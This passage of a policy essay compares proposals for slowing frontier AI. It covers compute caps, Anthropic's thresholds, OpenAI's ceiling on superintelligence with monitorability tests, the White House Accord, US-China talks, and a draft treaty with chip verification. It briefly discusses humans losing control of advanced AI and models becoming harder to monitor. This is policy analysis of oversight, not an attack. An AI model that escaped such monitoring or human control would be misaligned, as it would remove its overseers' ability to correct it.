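Capability thresholds slow a company down only if it can't show its model is safe enough, so somebody has to judge the evidence. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

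Companies might also learn to write risk reports that merely meet the requirements. In his blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He claims that Anthropic already keeps one safety document to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and another that it actually follows.

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that a company may use for AI research. Gan's model, described earlier, gives some reason to expect this to reduce the risk substantially, since a common limit on capability research cut the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75 to 6 percent. But Gan took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, so the result isn't independent support for its proposal. Counting chips is easier for an inspector than judging whether a model is trustworthy, but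 the inspector would still have to decide which experiments count as capability research, and companies would have an incentive to label as much as possible as safety work.

A cap slows every company, including one that has found a way to make its models safe. A threshold lets that company continue, but it also lets through a dangerous model whose developer has argued persuasively that it is safe. As long as nobody can reliably tell these two companies apart, a cap is the safer choice.

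### Incumbents and the power to say no

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's rules would let the leading companies write the law and shut out newcomers. He also complains, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

The complaint about newcomers is weaker if the law covers only the largest developers. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for models with dangerous capabilities and for very large developers. According to The Decoder, a company would be covered only if it trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups come near these limits. But a challenger that grew past them would face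 the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders, which would already have experienced compliance departments.

The exemption also creates a safety problem, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, then in about two years a small developer could use 10^24 calculations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 today. Anthropic therefore suggests reviewing the limits at least once a year and eventually basing them on what a model can do.

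Le Pogam's worry about officials is more serious, because a government that can block a company's most valuable product could use that power to win favours or punish critics. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would help if courts could review the decisions quickly. He also wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. That would limit the federal agency's power somewhat. But a lawsuit would be no remedy if the agency wrongly approved a model that caused an irreversible disaster.

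It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Some Democrats and their allies want much more than a limit on the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would remove American companies' fear of losing to each other, but not their fear of losing to a Chinese company.

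### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, a ceiling on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may be. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their case for a limit would therefore still partly hold if alignment research succeeded, whereas Amodei's case for slowing down gets weaker as that research succeeds.

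They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Following models has become harder as they have improved. They would use perplexity and other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8 every time would have a perplexity of 8.

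Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that companies already calculate, but they would all have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without lowering its perplexity, so a company could comply with a perplexity limit and still race. Perplexity is even less suited to a ceiling set relative to human ability. Language models have long been better than humans at predicting text, so a perplexity score can't show how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion. Altman called the ceiling a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

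Of the five conditions, OpenAI emphasises shared upside most. Altman and Brockman want many companies to succeed and no single winner. If every company believed that would happen, each would lose less by coming second. But they suggest no way to bring it about, such as a transfer from the winner to the rest. They are more concrete about exposure. OpenAI complains that it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that the more careful companies don't lose ground.

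### The White House Accord and the US-China dialogue

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

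A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent explained its aims on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The table's dates for the Accord come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which covers a meeting on 3 December.

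| | White House Accord | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with the US government | The US and Chinese governments |
| Subject | How companies monitor their own models | Testing before release, human control, and alerts about serious incidents |
| Next steps | External auditors and a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards and a review by each board by 31 January 2027 | Bessent expected Trump and Xi to advance it in Shenzhen in mid-November, with another summit likely in December |
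| Limit on speed | None | None announced |
| Penalty for a breach | None, since it is voluntary | None announced |

The Accord could improve trust if the auditors published findings that rivals could compare. However, each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards. Two companies could pass while taking very different precautions, so a rival would learn little from the results. The Accord also does almost nothing about advantage, because it doesn't limit speed.

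The dialogue with China may matter more in the long run, although the two governments have promised less. Bessent hopes it will prevent a misunderstanding. If each country warned the other about serious incidents, both would also learn how dangerous the technology was, and mutual racing might look worse to them, as the condition of shared downside requires. But a country that reports an incident also reveals what its models can do, so it has reason to stay silent about the most worrying cases.

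The Trump administration opposes slowing down even while it talks to China. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. That is a reason not to slow down alone, but it isn't a good reason to reject a slowdown that China would join and inspectors could verify, because the United States could keep its lead under such an agreement.

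### What China would be asked to accept

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" loses little strategic advantage and may make everyone much safer. He cites as a precedent the Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

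The comparison with missile treaties is less reassuring for China. If two countries halve their speed, the gap in capability between them stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to close it. A six-month lead would become a twelve-month lead. Missile treaties usually set roughly equal limits, whereas a common speed limit would preserve the leader's advantage. This makes it a good deal for the United States, contrary to what Trump's remark suggests, but China would probably want something in return.

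American policy offers China little. Amodei supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation of models, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and wants democracies to keep their large lead in it. These measures reduce the risk to America if it slows down and China doesn't. They also give China reason to suspect that their real aim is to keep it behind, and they withhold what it might most want from a deal. A leader could keep the controls as protection during negotiations and offer to relax some of them in exchange for inspection.

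### Plan A and a draft treaty

The AI Futures Project wants governments to go much further. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. The group's main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is for an international effort to pace AI as part of a broader set of policies. Lifland names Plan A as one example of the deal that the United States should seek with China. His other example, which he calls Plan S, is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

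Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules, and monitor runs above 10^22. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

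Verification is central to the plan because the members wouldn't trust one another. They would track AI chips and put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility where inspectors can check its use. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations, while a thousand hidden chips would take a month. The plan could therefore still work if inspectors missed many small groups of chips, but not if they missed a large one.

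Secret research is harder to catch because a small group can do it without a large building. It also weakens the limit on training. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a training run of 10^24 calculations would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^24 does today. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research as well as chips. They admit that advances in methods could still make the treaty less effective.

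Members could answer a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force against the facilities involved. Such threats might deter a small country or a company, but they are less believable against the United States or China, because an attack could start a nuclear war. A more credible threat is that if one superpower cheated, the other would resume development, much like the threats that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would work only if inspectors discovered the cheating early enough for the other side to catch up.

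Of these proposals, the draft treaty does best on those of the five conditions where the Accord does worst. It would reduce the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated, and it would require less trust. But its members would have to believe strongly in the shared downside, because they would give up most of the benefits of more advanced AI for an unknown number of years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

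The treaty would also concentrate power, since two governments would have great influence over who may use large numbers of chips. Each government might be tempted to exempt its own armed forces. A national regulator would struggle to prevent that, but under the treaty each superpower would have a strong interest in exposing the other's exemptions. Smaller countries would have less protection against the two acting together.

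Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project has since suggested that starting with domestic rules may be better. Domestic rules would be the kind of early sacrifice that the Baruch Plan lacked, but the United States would use up part of its lead until China followed.
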